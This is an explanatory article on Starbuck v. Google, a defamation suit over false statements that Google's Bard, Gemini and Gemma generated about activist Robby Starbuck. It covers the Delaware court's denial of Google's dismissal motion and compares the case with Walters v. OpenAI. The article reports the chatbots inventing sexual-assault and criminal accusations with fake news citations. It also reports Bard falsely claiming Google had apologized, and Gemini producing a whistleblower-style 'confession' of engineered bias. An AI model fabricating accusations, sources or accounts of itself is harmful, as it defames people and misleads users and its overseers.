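# Starbuck v. Google: the defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI

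## The false statements, the people involved and the course of the case

The American activist Robby Starbuck filed *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a defamation lawsuit, in the Superior Court of Delaware on October 22, 2025. He alleges that Google's AI products generated false statements about him, including that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. The accusations are fabricated, and Google does not claim that they are true. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's request to end the case, without deciding whether Google is liable. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion recorded six days after the ruling, the law scholars Volokh and Bambauer treat the suit as one of the first major defamation cases over generative AI.

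### Starbuck and Google's AI products

Starbuck is a filmmaker, journalist and activist who lives in Tennessee. He became known for social media campaigns against corporate diversity, equity and inclusion programs. His targets included Walmart and Harley-Davidson, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Fox News also describes him as a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

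The suit involves three Google products: Bard, Gemini and Gemma. The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, written by Starbuck's lawyers (Baughman, Deol, Franklin-Murdock and colleagues, 2025), begins with Bard, Google's first public chatbot, which opened for early access in March 2023. Google announced a newer model, Gemini, that December and merged Bard into it on February 8, 2024, keeping only the Gemini name. By May 2025, the Gemini app had more than 400 million monthly users. Gemma is a related family of models. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Starbuck's lawyers call Gemma a chatbot and say it is powered by Gemini.

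All of these are large language models, software that generates text, called output, in reply to a user's prompt. A hallucination is false output stated as fact. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, attributes hallucinations to the way the models predict text from statistical patterns, with no built-in step that checks it against the facts. A newspaper's name, a headline and a web address are text too, so a model can generate a convincing citation for an article that nobody wrote.

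### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Adams (2026), in the opinion in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory in character and refer to the plaintiff, and the defendant must have published it. A third party must understand it as defamatory, and there must be injury. "Publication" here means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject, so an output that only Starbuck read would not count.

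Starbuck framed his single claim as defamation per se, which covers false statements so serious that certain states do not require proof of specific financial loss. Google argues that Tennessee law should govern the claim, which would affect what Starbuck must show about harm.

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan*, a 1964 Supreme Court decision, public figures who sue for defamation must also prove "actual malice". A defendant acts with actual malice if it knows that a statement is false or recklessly disregards whether it is. The plaintiff does not have to show ill will, but must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that decides most civil cases. Both sides agreed, for the purposes of Google's motion, that Starbuck is a public figure.

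How much a plaintiff must show also depends on the stage of the case. In a motion to dismiss, which comes at the start, the defendant argues that the complaint states no valid claim even if everything in it is true, and the judge looks at no evidence. Summary judgment comes after discovery, when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The judge can then rule without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

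Delaware has an unusually low standard for letting a complaint proceed. Recovery need only be "reasonably conceivable", which Delaware's courts place close to mere possibility, while federal courts require a claim to be plausible. Adams therefore took Starbuck's factual allegations as true for the motion only, and wrote that she did not mean to express agreement with them. Most of the account below comes from Starbuck's complaint, and nobody has yet tested it under oath.

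### Bard in 2023 and the first warnings

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard was tying him to Richard Spencer, a well-known white supremacist. It described him as an admirer who had attended Spencer's events and later distanced himself to improve his image. These claims were false. Starbuck has never supported Spencer and, according to the complaint, has never made a public statement about him. When he asked for sources, Bard returned links to articles in the *New York Times* and the *Daily Beast*, along with videos, social media posts and two books. None of this material existed. Some of the links were dead, and others opened real websites that did not contain it.

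Bard also generated arguments for executing Starbuck. It refused a similar request about "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and Starbuck's lawyers cite the difference as a sign of political animus in the software. One pair of prompts is weak evidence for that, since a chatbot's refusals can change with the wording and from one attempt to the next. Starbuck then asked Bard whether it had lied about him. It answered that the falsehoods dated back to October 2023 and falsely added that Google had apologized to him.

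On December 13, 2023, Starbuck posted on X about the outputs and asked for a retraction. He tagged Google's corporate account, its AI division, its chief executive Sundar Pichai and its chief scientist Jeff Dean. A Google employee who had tested Bard early on and knew two engineers who worked on it wrote to him the same day. He emailed her the details at her request.

Starbuck posted again on February 22, 2024, tagging Pichai and Jack Krawczyk, a senior director on Bard. Krawczyk began following Starbuck's account. Two days later the employee emailed to apologize for not being able to help and said she had resigned the day before. The lines Starbuck's lawyers quote from her email include no reason for her resignation, so nothing so far connects it with his complaint.

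Starbuck alleges that the false outputs continued after that, but Adams noted that the complaint does not make clear what, if anything, Google's products generated about him between February 2024 and the end of July 2025.

### The suit against Meta

Fortune reported that in August 2024, during Starbuck's campaign against Harley-Davidson, a dealership attacked him by posting a screenshot from Meta's chatbot. The chatbot had falsely claimed that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025, in the same Delaware court as the Google suit. The complaint in *Starbuck v Meta* (2025) alleges that the chatbot also falsely said he had been arrested and charged over the riot.

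Starbuck and Meta settled that August, and Starbuck advised Meta on AI issues as part of the settlement, according to *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements* (Brittain, Reuters, 2025). The settlement did not resolve whether Meta would have been liable.

The false January 6 claim also appears in the Google case, although a different company built the models. By August 2025, news coverage of the Meta suit had put Starbuck's name next to the riot many times, which may have strengthened the association in text that language models draw on. That is a guess, and Starbuck himself says Google engineered its AI to harm him.

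### The legal notices and the 22 statements

Starbuck's lawyers sent Google two letters about the false outputs, on July 31 and August 12, 2025. They formally served at least one through Google's registered agent, and Google's legal support team confirmed receipt. Neither side has filed the letters with the court, so Adams did not know which false statements they identified. One of the main disputes in the case is how much the letters prove about what Google knew.

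Paragraph 100 of the complaint lists the 22 statements that Starbuck is suing over. The first five date from August 14, 2025, two days after the second letter, and the last from October 17, five days before he filed suit. All of them are false. The table groups them by subject.

| False claim about Starbuck | Statements | Dates in 2025 | Product named in the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual misconduct, or accusations of it | 9 | August 14 (three), August 21 (two), August 26, September 9, October 1, October 9 | Gemma to August 21, then Gemini |
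| Other abuse, of an invented ex-wife and a nanny among others | 2 | August 14 and 15 | Gemma |
| Stalking, restraining orders, convictions and other criminal history | 5 | August 16, August 19 (three), October 9 | Gemma in August, Gemini in October |
| Taking part in the January 6 riot | 4 | August 15, 20, 21 and 27 | Gemma on August 15 and 21, Gemini on August 27, none given for August 20 |
| Claiming military service he never performed | 1 | August 14 | Gemma |
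| Shooting a man in the leg | 1 | October 17 | "Google AI" |

Starbuck was in Tennessee on January 6, 2021. According to the complaint, he has no criminal record and no ex-wife, he has never claimed to have served in the military, and nobody had accused him of sexual misconduct before Google's products generated the claim.

Fifteen of the 22 fall between August 14 and 21. This clustering suggests planned rounds of questioning more than chance discoveries by strangers, though the complaint seldom gives the prompts or identifies who typed them. It attributes a set of outputs from August 15 to queries by an unnamed third party.

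The list in paragraph 100 of the complaint also paraphrases what the software generated, and sometimes states it more strongly. According to the October 1 entry, Starbuck "engaged in" several sexual assaults, but the outputs described elsewhere in the complaint were accounts of women alleging assaults. An August 21 entry places him inside the Capitol, but the underlying output described an image of him that appeared to be taken inside a doorway, along with his supposed denial that he had gone in. No such image exists, and he never made the denial. These differences may not matter much to the outcome, because a false report that women have accused a man of assault can ruin him as surely as a false statement that he committed it. But defamation cases often depend on exact words, and the full transcripts will be among the first things Google wants to see.

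Starbuck's lawyers also describe fabricated claims that are not among the 22. One was Gemma's false claim that his name was in the flight logs of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's private jet. Another was the false claim that a grand jury in Georgia had subpoenaed him over attempts to overturn the 2020 election.

### How the outputs supported themselves

On August 14, Gemma falsely stated that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, and cited articles in the *Daily Beast* and on the news site Mediaite. Neither the women nor the articles existed. When questioned further, Gemma produced a retraction that included the words "I fabricated that information". Later that day it repeated the false claim, this time citing a 2022 article in the *Tennessee Holler* with a journalist's byline, an article in *Rolling Stone* and another from NBC News. The links did not lead to any articles.

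Gemma outputs cited the imaginary *Rolling Stone* article again on August 15 and August 21, and a Gemini output cited it on October 1, each time for a different false story. It is hard to tell why without the prompts. The models may have cited the article again on their own, or a user may have asked about it first, as happened at least once on August 15.

Other citations included real details. One output attributed a nonexistent *Wall Street Journal* article of November 2023 to a reporter who works there. For the false January 6 claim, Gemma cited the report of the congressional committee that investigated the riot, which exists but does not mention Starbuck. A link in another answer opened Mediaite's general news page. Mediaite later covered the suit, and its article *Lawsuit Accuses Google's AI of Fabricating News Articles That Never Existed* lists Mediaite among the outlets that Google's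 AI had cited. Someone glancing at these citations would have seen familiar names and a date, without learning that the links led to nothing.

### The complaint and Google's public reply

Starbuck asks for compensation that his lawyers estimate at more than $15 million, and for punitive damages. He also wants a permanent injunction requiring Google to ensure that its AI does not repeat any statement a court has found defamatory. The Superior Court ordinarily cannot grant injunctions, but Delaware's Court of Chancery can. If Starbuck proves at trial that the statements are false, his lawyers plan to ask for the case to be transferred to that court or for the trial judge to sit temporarily on it.

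Google responded through the press on the day of the filing or soon after. Its spokesperson, José Castañeda, said that most of the claims related to hallucinations in Bard that Google had addressed in 2023. He added that all language models hallucinate, and that Google discloses this and works to reduce it. Castañeda ended the statement, which Brittain reported, by saying that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading."

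Google's point about Bard does not fit the complaint. All 22 statements date from August to October 2025, at least 18 months after Google retired the Bard name, and Starbuck's lawyers attribute none of them to Bard. Google may have meant the complaint's narrative as a whole, but about 16 paragraphs of that concern Bard and more than 40 concern the 2025 outputs. Even for Bard, a fix in 2023 is doubtful, because Starbuck first complained in mid-December of that year and was still complaining about Bard's outputs the following February.

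Castañeda's remark about creative prompting has more merit, because some of the questions were leading. Someone asked Gemma how many victims Starbuck had, and it generated a figure of at least eight. On August 21, however, a user asked only whether anyone had accused Starbuck of sexual assault. Gemma generated a warning to be cautious, followed by a detailed accusation from a woman who does not exist. That question takes no creativity, and someone checking on Starbuck might well ask it.

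### The motion, the ruling and the present position

Google moved to dismiss on November 17, 2025, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, harm or actual malice. For the motion, it assumed that an AI output can be defamatory. It did not rely in court on the claim that Bard was to blame. Starbuck's lawyers filed their opposition on December 22, and Google replied on January 19, 2026. Adams heard argument on March 3 and took the matter under advisement on April 6, once she had the transcript.

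Adams denied the motion in its entirety on July 24, 2026. She wrote that the case opens "a new frontier for defamation law", but that she could decide the motion on established precedent and Delaware's lenient pleading standard.

Adams wrote in the ruling that Starbuck is not suing over Bard's statements. They matter only as background, because Starbuck argues that Google's failure to act on his early warnings is evidence of what it knew later. Some accounts of the ruling get this wrong. The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal says Adams allowed claims over Bard's statements, including the false link to Spencer and the arguments for Starbuck's execution. OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, also attributes the false statements to Bard.

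The denial moves the case toward discovery. It is not a final judgment, so Google could not appeal immediately without permission. In mid-September, *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, discussed Starbuck's theory of actual malice as still in contention. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published reports of a settlement, an appeal, a trial date or any further ruling, though the court's docket may contain unreported filings.

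## Whether anyone else saw and believed the statements, and what harm they did

Starbuck has to show that someone other than himself received the 22 statements. Google argued that he "has not alleged who received any" of them, or under what circumstances. His complaint rarely gives the prompts, and it names no one the outputs misled. Google also told the court that Starbuck deliberately misused its AI tools to produce the hallucinations, as Brittain reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (2025). Starbuck's lawyer Krista Baughman called that argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming."

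### Who typed the prompts

Google describes the complaint as a record of someone misusing developer tools to induce hallucinations. It is probably referring to Gemma. By mid-November 2025 Google had removed Gemma from AI Studio, a site where programmers try out its models, and offered the removal as a sufficient answer to Gemma's defamatory outputs, according to a letter to Pichai from Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025). Programmers are a smaller and warier audience than the general public, but Starbuck's lawyers attribute only 14 of the 22 statements to Gemma. They attribute six to Gemini, which has a mass audience. Blackburn also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma.

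It matters who typed the prompts, partly because an output that only Starbuck read was never published. A plaintiff who deliberately draws out a defamatory statement about himself has also generally consented to it, so he may have no claim even if a friend or an assistant typed the prompt. Chatbots make this problem more common because anyone can ask one about himself as often as he likes. The law firm Benesch adds that when a chatbot generates a statement only in response to a prompt, it is unclear whether the platform, the user or nobody published it.

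If Starbuck's own side ran many of the August queries, which would fit the way the statements cluster, those outputs may not count. They could still be useful evidence, because a neutral question that produced a false accusation for a tester probably produced something similar for strangers. Google's records might show whether it did, though Google would normally have no record of what people generate by running Gemma on their own computers.

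Other plaintiffs can more easily argue that their prompts did not invite the false statements. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results. He alleges that a query about his net worth produced the false answer that his name "refers to a criminal". The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

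### The people who allegedly received the outputs

Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received false outputs, but he doesn't specify who read which output, or when. The unnamed third party who allegedly submitted queries on August 15 would also be a recipient, but if that person was working for Starbuck, Google will argue that Starbuck consented to the publication.

In 2025 a woman asked Starbuck whether it was true that "all those women" had accused him. She explained that her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes, and that one member had pulled up a "biography" from Google AI that falsely said he had been accused of assault. Starbuck told her the claim was false and showed her on his phone that other companies' chatbots did not generate it. On another occasion a stranger told Starbuck he believed the false claim that Starbuck had taken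 part in the January 6 riot, because of what he had read on Google AI.

The allegation about the mothers' group helps Starbuck the most. Its members were making a decision about him, they had no apparent reason to trick the software, and at least one of them took the output seriously enough to ask about it. But the complaint does not say what the group decided, and it dates both encounters only to 2025. The 22 statements Starbuck is suing over begin on August 14, so if the group read its biography of him that spring, the falsehood it read is not part of the suit.

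In his last and by far largest allegation, Starbuck quotes a Gemini output that put the number of users who had received its falsehoods about him at 2,843,917.

### From 2.8 million users to the 22 statements

Google objected that Starbuck was inconsistent in asking the court to believe software that most of his complaint describes as making things up about him. Adams answered that Google was asking her to infer that its AI never told the truth, when at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor. With no evidence yet about what the software can do, she thought it at least possible that the software tracks its users, that it had counted correctly, and that Starbuck had not manipulated it into answering.

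Adams reasoned that if the figure was right, people other than Starbuck received something false about him. Someone must also have received the 22 statements, either Starbuck alone or a group that included some of the 2.8 million. She chose the second, again because it was the inference more favorable to Starbuck.

That people received "something false" is weak evidence that they received these particular statements. The complaint's chronology dates Gemini's figure to September 9, before four of the 22 statements were made, so a count made that day could not include people who received those four. (Another paragraph of the complaint gives the same number as of the filing date, six weeks later.) The figure might also include people who received Bard's falsehoods, which are not part of the claim. Adams did not discuss these points, and under Delaware's standard they may not have changed her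 answer.

She did warn that it "may prove challenging for Starbuck later in the case" to show that third parties had received the statements. His counsel had conceded at the hearing that Google would want to know the names of the two people who approached him and question them under oath, and said that this was "probably our problem at that stage".

Adams's ruling on this point rested mainly on Delaware's pleading standard, under which courts accept even vague allegations as true if they give the defendant notice of the claim, but need not accept bare conclusions. Google relied on *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners*, in which a Delaware court dismissed a defamation claim that did not indicate, even generally, who had received the statement. Adams found that Starbuck had alleged more. Delaware courts have accepted descriptions of recipients as loose as "members of the community", and Google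 cited no case requiring a plaintiff to name the recipients he knows of.

Google also argued that defamation complaints should have to meet a higher pleading standard because early dismissal protects free speech. Adams traced that idea through two earlier Delaware decisions to federal cases, including one about summary judgment, and found no Delaware authority that definitively raises the standard.

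She added that under Google's position, victims of mass publication would have to describe how thousands or millions of readers came across a statement. For a circulated newspaper or magazine, she noted, courts presume that somebody read the article. The comparison is limited because every subscriber to a newspaper gets the same article, while a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, and two people who ask the same question may get different ones. Proof that a million people asked about Starbuck would not prove that any of them received a given statement.

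### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Google's main precedent was *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that won that case for OpenAI, also represents Google against Starbuck.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of the events, citing the chat logs and testimony. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, had seen a press release about the suit and wanted a summary of the legal complaint. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them correctly.

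Riehl then started a new session and gave ChatGPT only a web address. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet. When he entered the address again, it summarized an imaginary lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer. On his next attempt, the output named the defendant as Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and Riehl's friend for more than a decade. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it.

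Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT invented one. He searched online and found no such accusation, and the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. The head of the foundation told him the story was completely made up. Riehl established all this within about 90 minutes and never published the claim. The next day he and Walters each entered the same prompts word for word, but ChatGPT did not repeat the false claim.

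Riehl had twice agreed to terms of use which stated that output might be incorrect, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". He also knew from earlier use that it sometimes gave "flat-out fictional" answers. He mostly disbelieved the output, but he testified that for part of the session he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters, in files that were not public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the output that way.

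Walters's suit against OpenAI, like Starbuck's against Google, survived a motion to dismiss. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's January 2024 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons. After discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each enough to end the case, as Tedone notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026).

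The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Cason reached this result by two tests. The reasonable-reader test is objective and concerns whether a reasonable person, seeing the statement in context, could take it as stating actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason applied it to a reader in Riehl's position, who had received repeated warnings and had just learned that ChatGPT could not open the link. ChatGPT also had no information about the period when the foundation sued. She concluded that such a reader would not have believed the output without trying to verify it. The actual-belief test is subjective and concerns what the real recipient thought. Riehl did not believe the claim, so it did not defame Walters to him.

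The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Goldman quotes this part of the order in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistaken output no matter how much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Cason also classed him as a public figure and found no actual malice. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company went to "great lengths" to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not rebut him.

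The third ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that he had suffered no harm. According to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), Cason held that this admission rebutted any presumption of damage, even if the statement was defamatory per se. Walters also could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

How much the ruling protects other AI companies depends on how much of it is based on the warnings. Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a "neighborhood gossip" who passes on a rumor after saying it may not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but observed that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, little is left of this kind of litigation. According to an AEI commentary, one benefit of the result is that it gives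 AI companies an incentive to be open about their products' errors.

The gossip comparison seems right about warnings on their own. OpenAI's brief relied partly on cases about exaggeration, such as a remark that a news network "really literally is paid Russian propaganda", which viewers can tell is not meant literally. But a user who reads a general warning under a chatbot's answer learns only that some answers are wrong, and may reasonably still think this one is probably right. When the answer accuses someone of sexual assault, even that belief can harm the person accused. Riehl, however, had much more than a general warning, because he had the real document.

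Lambert thinks the facts of *Walters* are unlikely to recur and says the ruling leaves open what happens if many people receive an output, a recipient believes it, or the plaintiff has notified the company. Starbuck alleges that all three happened in his case.

### Why the Delaware court set *Walters* aside

Adams rejected the test of actual belief, writing that Delaware law does not require a plaintiff to prove or plead that the recipient believed the statement. She cited *Feldman v. Marks*, whose holding is slightly different. It requires a plaintiff to show only that a third party "would understand" a statement as defamatory, and a person can understand an accusation while doubting it. Google did not argue that Tennessee's rule is any different. Adams also thought the two people who approached Starbuck helped his case, since neither had dismissed the output without considering it.

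Adams left the reasonable-reader test for later because Cason had applied it to a full record, including the chat logs and Riehl's testimony, while she had only a complaint. She found nothing in *Walters* to suggest that a plaintiff must describe each recipient's circumstances at the outset. She reasoned that such a requirement would make plaintiffs conduct thorough discovery before discovery begins.

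The record also lacked the information Adams needed to weigh Google's argument that its accuracy warnings meant no reasonable person could rely on the outputs. The complaint did not mention any warnings, and Google had not attached them as an exhibit. Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without formal proof, but she declined. She did not know what the warnings said in August 2025, how prominent they were, or whether they appeared to the users who asked about Starbuck.

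Those details could decide the issue, and they may differ by product. A line under every Gemini answer would help Google more than a clause in its terms of service. Someone running Gemma through another company's software might see no warning from Google. A warning on one screen also might not reach everyone who heard the claim. In the mothers' group, one member pulled up the biography, and the others may only have heard about it from her. The fake citations matter too, because a reader who sees a false accusation attributed to *Rolling Stone* and NBC News has some reason to think someone has already checked it.

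### Harm and the choice between two states' laws

Starbuck alleges damage to his reputation, relationships and career, the cost of counteracting the false statements, and emotional harm. He describes only the emotional harm in much detail. He says he repeatedly fears that people he meets secretly believe the false accusations, and that someone will attack him, his wife or his children. He also says that in the year before he sued, police arrested a person for threatening to kill him, and that the FBI is investigating other death threats. The assassination of the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025 made the fear worse.

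The complaint does not identify a lost contract or customer. By comparison, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, says customers ended their relationships with it after seeing a false AI statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River sued Google over the statement, and Lambert also describes that case.

Google argued that Tennessee law applies and that Starbuck's claim fails under it. Tennessee does not recognize defamation per se, and in *Memphis Publishing Co. v. Nichols* (1978) the state's supreme court held that courts cannot presume damages from a defamatory statement. Google said Starbuck had not identified any specific injury to his reputation and had alleged too little about his distress.

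Starbuck's lawyers replied with a later decision of the same court, *West v. Media General* (2001). Under *West*, a plaintiff does not always have to prove out-of-pocket losses, because evidence of humiliation, emotional distress or injury to standing in the community is enough. Adams agreed that the alleged distress was enough for the claim to proceed. She cited a 2025 Tennessee appeal, *Austin v. Plese*, in which the court took away the award for reputational damage but let the defamation claim stand. Starbuck had labeled his claim defamation per se, but she judged it by the substance of what he alleged.

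This also meant that Adams did not need to choose between Delaware and Tennessee law. A Delaware court makes that choice only if it would change the outcome, and then applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Here the choice would not have changed the outcome, because Google had not argued that the claim fails under Delaware law and Adams had found that it survives under Tennessee law.

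The question of which state's law applies could easily come back. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, and a plaintiff's home state usually counts for a lot in defamation cases. The two states' laws may differ on how a jury sets damages. Delaware law might let the jury presume some damage to his reputation, while Tennessee law would require evidence of an actual injury. Under Tennessee law, much of his claim, which his lawyers put at more than $15 million, might have to rest on his distress. Google could then argue that much of his fear has other causes, because his own complaint describes credible threats of violence that he would face "even without Google's defamation".

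## Whether Google knew the statements were false

Because Starbuck is suing as a public figure, he must prove actual malice, meaning that Google knew the 22 statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He told Fox News in October 2025 that Google had had two years to fix the problem and that its failure to do so was "pure malice" even if it began as negligence (Penley, 2025, *Google hit with lawsuit over AI 'hallucinations'*). Negligence alone, however, is never actual malice. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson*, a 1968 Supreme Court decision, a defendant is reckless if it had serious doubts about a statement's truth and published it anyway. Applying that test to a company as large as Google raises the question of whose doubts count.

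### Whose knowledge counts

Adams took the rule from *Page v. Oath*, a 2022 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Under that rule, a plaintiff suing an institution must show that the people in it who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Showing that the organization as a whole had the information is not enough.

The phrase comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The newspaper had printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Supreme Court held that the files did not prove actual malice, because the employees responsible for the advertisement had not checked them. Google could make a similar argument about a letter that never left its legal department.

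Nobody at Google wrote or approved the outputs about Starbuck, as a reporter and an editor usually would at a newspaper. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* lists, among the defenses open to AI companies, the argument that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot meet the test for actual malice. That seems right about the moment when a model generates a sentence, but people decide whether to keep the model running and what to do about a complaint. Starbuck's strongest argument concerns those decisions.

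Adams also looked beyond authorship, referring to the people "responsible for policing" the outputs and noting that creating and managing such tools is a team effort. This gives Starbuck more people to investigate, but it could make his case harder to prove. If a lawyer at Google read his complaint but an engineer who could have acted on it never heard of it, neither may have had actual malice. Starbuck would need evidence connecting the two, such as a forwarded email or an internal report.

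He would also need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Google argued repeatedly that he had to "plead" it to that standard, but Adams called this incorrect because the standard applies to proof after discovery. Delaware's rules let a plaintiff allege malice in general terms and prove it later from circumstances such as a motive, a refusal to retract or a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it.

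Fabrication can also count as evidence of actual malice, so Adams thought the invented news articles supported Starbuck. This looks like one of the weaker points in the ruling, because a reporter who makes up a source knows it does not exist, while a model can generate a false citation without anyone at the company knowing.

### What the legal notices could prove

The legal notices of July 31 and August 12, 2025 came before all 22 statements, the first of which dates from August 14. In *Walters*, nobody had warned OpenAI in advance, and Adams treated this as a real difference between the cases. The law scholar Eugene Volokh similarly wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* that it might be enough for actual malice if Starbuck can prove that the false outputs continued after Google's executives and lawyers knew of them.

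Two days is very little time to trace and correct a fault in a language model, although Google had already had the first letter for two weeks. The later statements are stronger evidence for Starbuck. Fifteen of the 22 came within nine days of the second letter, but the last, a false claim that he had shot a man, came 66 days after it. His lawyers attribute six of the last seven to Gemini, which Google runs itself, so the statements made longest after the second letter mostly come from the product that Google could most easily change.

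Among other objections to the notices, Google argued that Starbuck should have disclosed their contents. Adams replied that Delaware's lenient pleading standard did not require that, and that Google had not filed the notices either. Google was asking her to assume the worst for Starbuck about documents it could have shown her. Both sides presumably have copies, so the fact that neither filed them is weak evidence of how detailed they are.

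Google also objected that the letters had gone to lawyers, not engineers. Adams found no binding precedent requiring Starbuck to contact the responsible people directly, and she was not convinced that the legal department had no part in policing the outputs. After discovery, Starbuck will have to show who read the letters and what authority they had.

The earlier warnings, on X in December 2023 and February 2024, concerned Bard and false claims that are not part of the suit. Adams declined to disregard them because Google had merged Bard into Gemini and the two might share "a defamatory design". The warnings probably prove little about August 2025, when the false claims were different and mostly came from Gemma, not Gemini. They might still show that Google had no working process for handling such complaints, though that alone sounds more like negligence.

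Google's remaining objection was that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams responded in a footnote that Google had cited no case requiring him to. She also outlined what he might prove, which still includes Google's ability to act: that the letters identified the same 22 claims, that they reached the people who police the outputs, and that those people did nothing "even while they could do so".

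I would expect the content of the letters to matter more than who received them.

They predate all 22 statements, so they can only have described earlier outputs. If Starbuck's lawyers reported a false accusation of sexual assault, and Gemini later generated it again with a different invented woman, a jury could reasonably find that Google knew the claim was false. Google's knowledge is harder to show for the shooting claim, because the complaint describes no earlier version of it. Starbuck would have to argue that anyone who knew the software kept inventing crimes for him must have doubted every new crime it attributed to him. That argument is fair, but it relies on Google knowing about a pattern rather than a particular falsehood.

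James Keene's suit against Google has firmer evidence that the company knew. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene complained three times in May and June 2025 or shortly afterwards about AI Overviews, some of which falsely stated that he was serving a life sentence. He alleges that Google apologized each time and called the statements AI errors. An apology suggests that someone at Google understood and accepted the complaint. Starbuck has so far alleged only that Google's legal support team confirmed receipt.

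Google also argued that its accuracy warnings to users negate any inference of malice. Lambert explains that such warnings counted against actual malice in *Walters*, but Adams again postponed deciding the effect of Google's. The warnings will probably help Google less if Starbuck proves specific notice, because telling users that some answers are wrong does not address an answer the company already knows is wrong.

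### The chatbot's "admissions"

Starbuck's other theory is that Google meant to defame him. It rests mainly on Gemini outputs that his lawyers describe as admissions. On September 9, 2025, in response to a user's prompt, Gemini generated a statement that it had a "dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. The output attributed this to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google executives disagree with politically, and included the figure of 2.8 million users. Starbuck alleges that a later output added that Google wanted to silence a critic of its censorship policies, and that Gemini was disclosing this to expose the company.

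Google blamed manipulative prompts for these outputs, but Adams again refused to assume at this stage that it was right. She wrote that the capabilities of such tools are "not yet universally understood", so it was possible that Gemini had examined its own programming, learned that Google built it to defame people like Starbuck, and reported this accurately. She called the theory sensational but would not disregard it before discovery. Calvert also calls it sensational in his commentary, whose title refers to a chatbot that "allegedly rats out its maker".

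Volokh had already dismissed the outputs as "red herrings" when Starbuck filed the suit. He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that an AI's statements about the facts or the law are neither admissions by the defendant nor evidence of what the facts and law are. Actual malice depends on what the company knew, not on what the AI "knew".

Starbuck's own complaint supports Volokh. Bard's false claim of an apology in 2023 means that at least one of Google's chatbots had already made something up about Google's conduct toward him. On the same day that Gemini produced the "engineered bias" output, it attributed false accusations to four women who do not exist. The "engineered bias" output reads like a whistleblower's confession, a familiar kind of story that a model could easily produce if the user's questions pointed that way. The complaint does not include the user's questions.

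### What language models can report about themselves

Research on other companies' models gives Adams's assumption a little support. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of choosing the riskier option that never described the choices as risky. When they asked the model about itself, its answers included words such as "bold". A model's answers about itself can therefore sometimes reflect a tendency it acquired in training, even when nothing in the training data named that tendency.

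Other experiments showed that this ability is unreliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, inserted the internal pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Even under the most favorable settings, the best model detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time.

A model can also give a plausible but wrong account of how it works. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It used parallel pathways, one estimating the rough size of the answer and another working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

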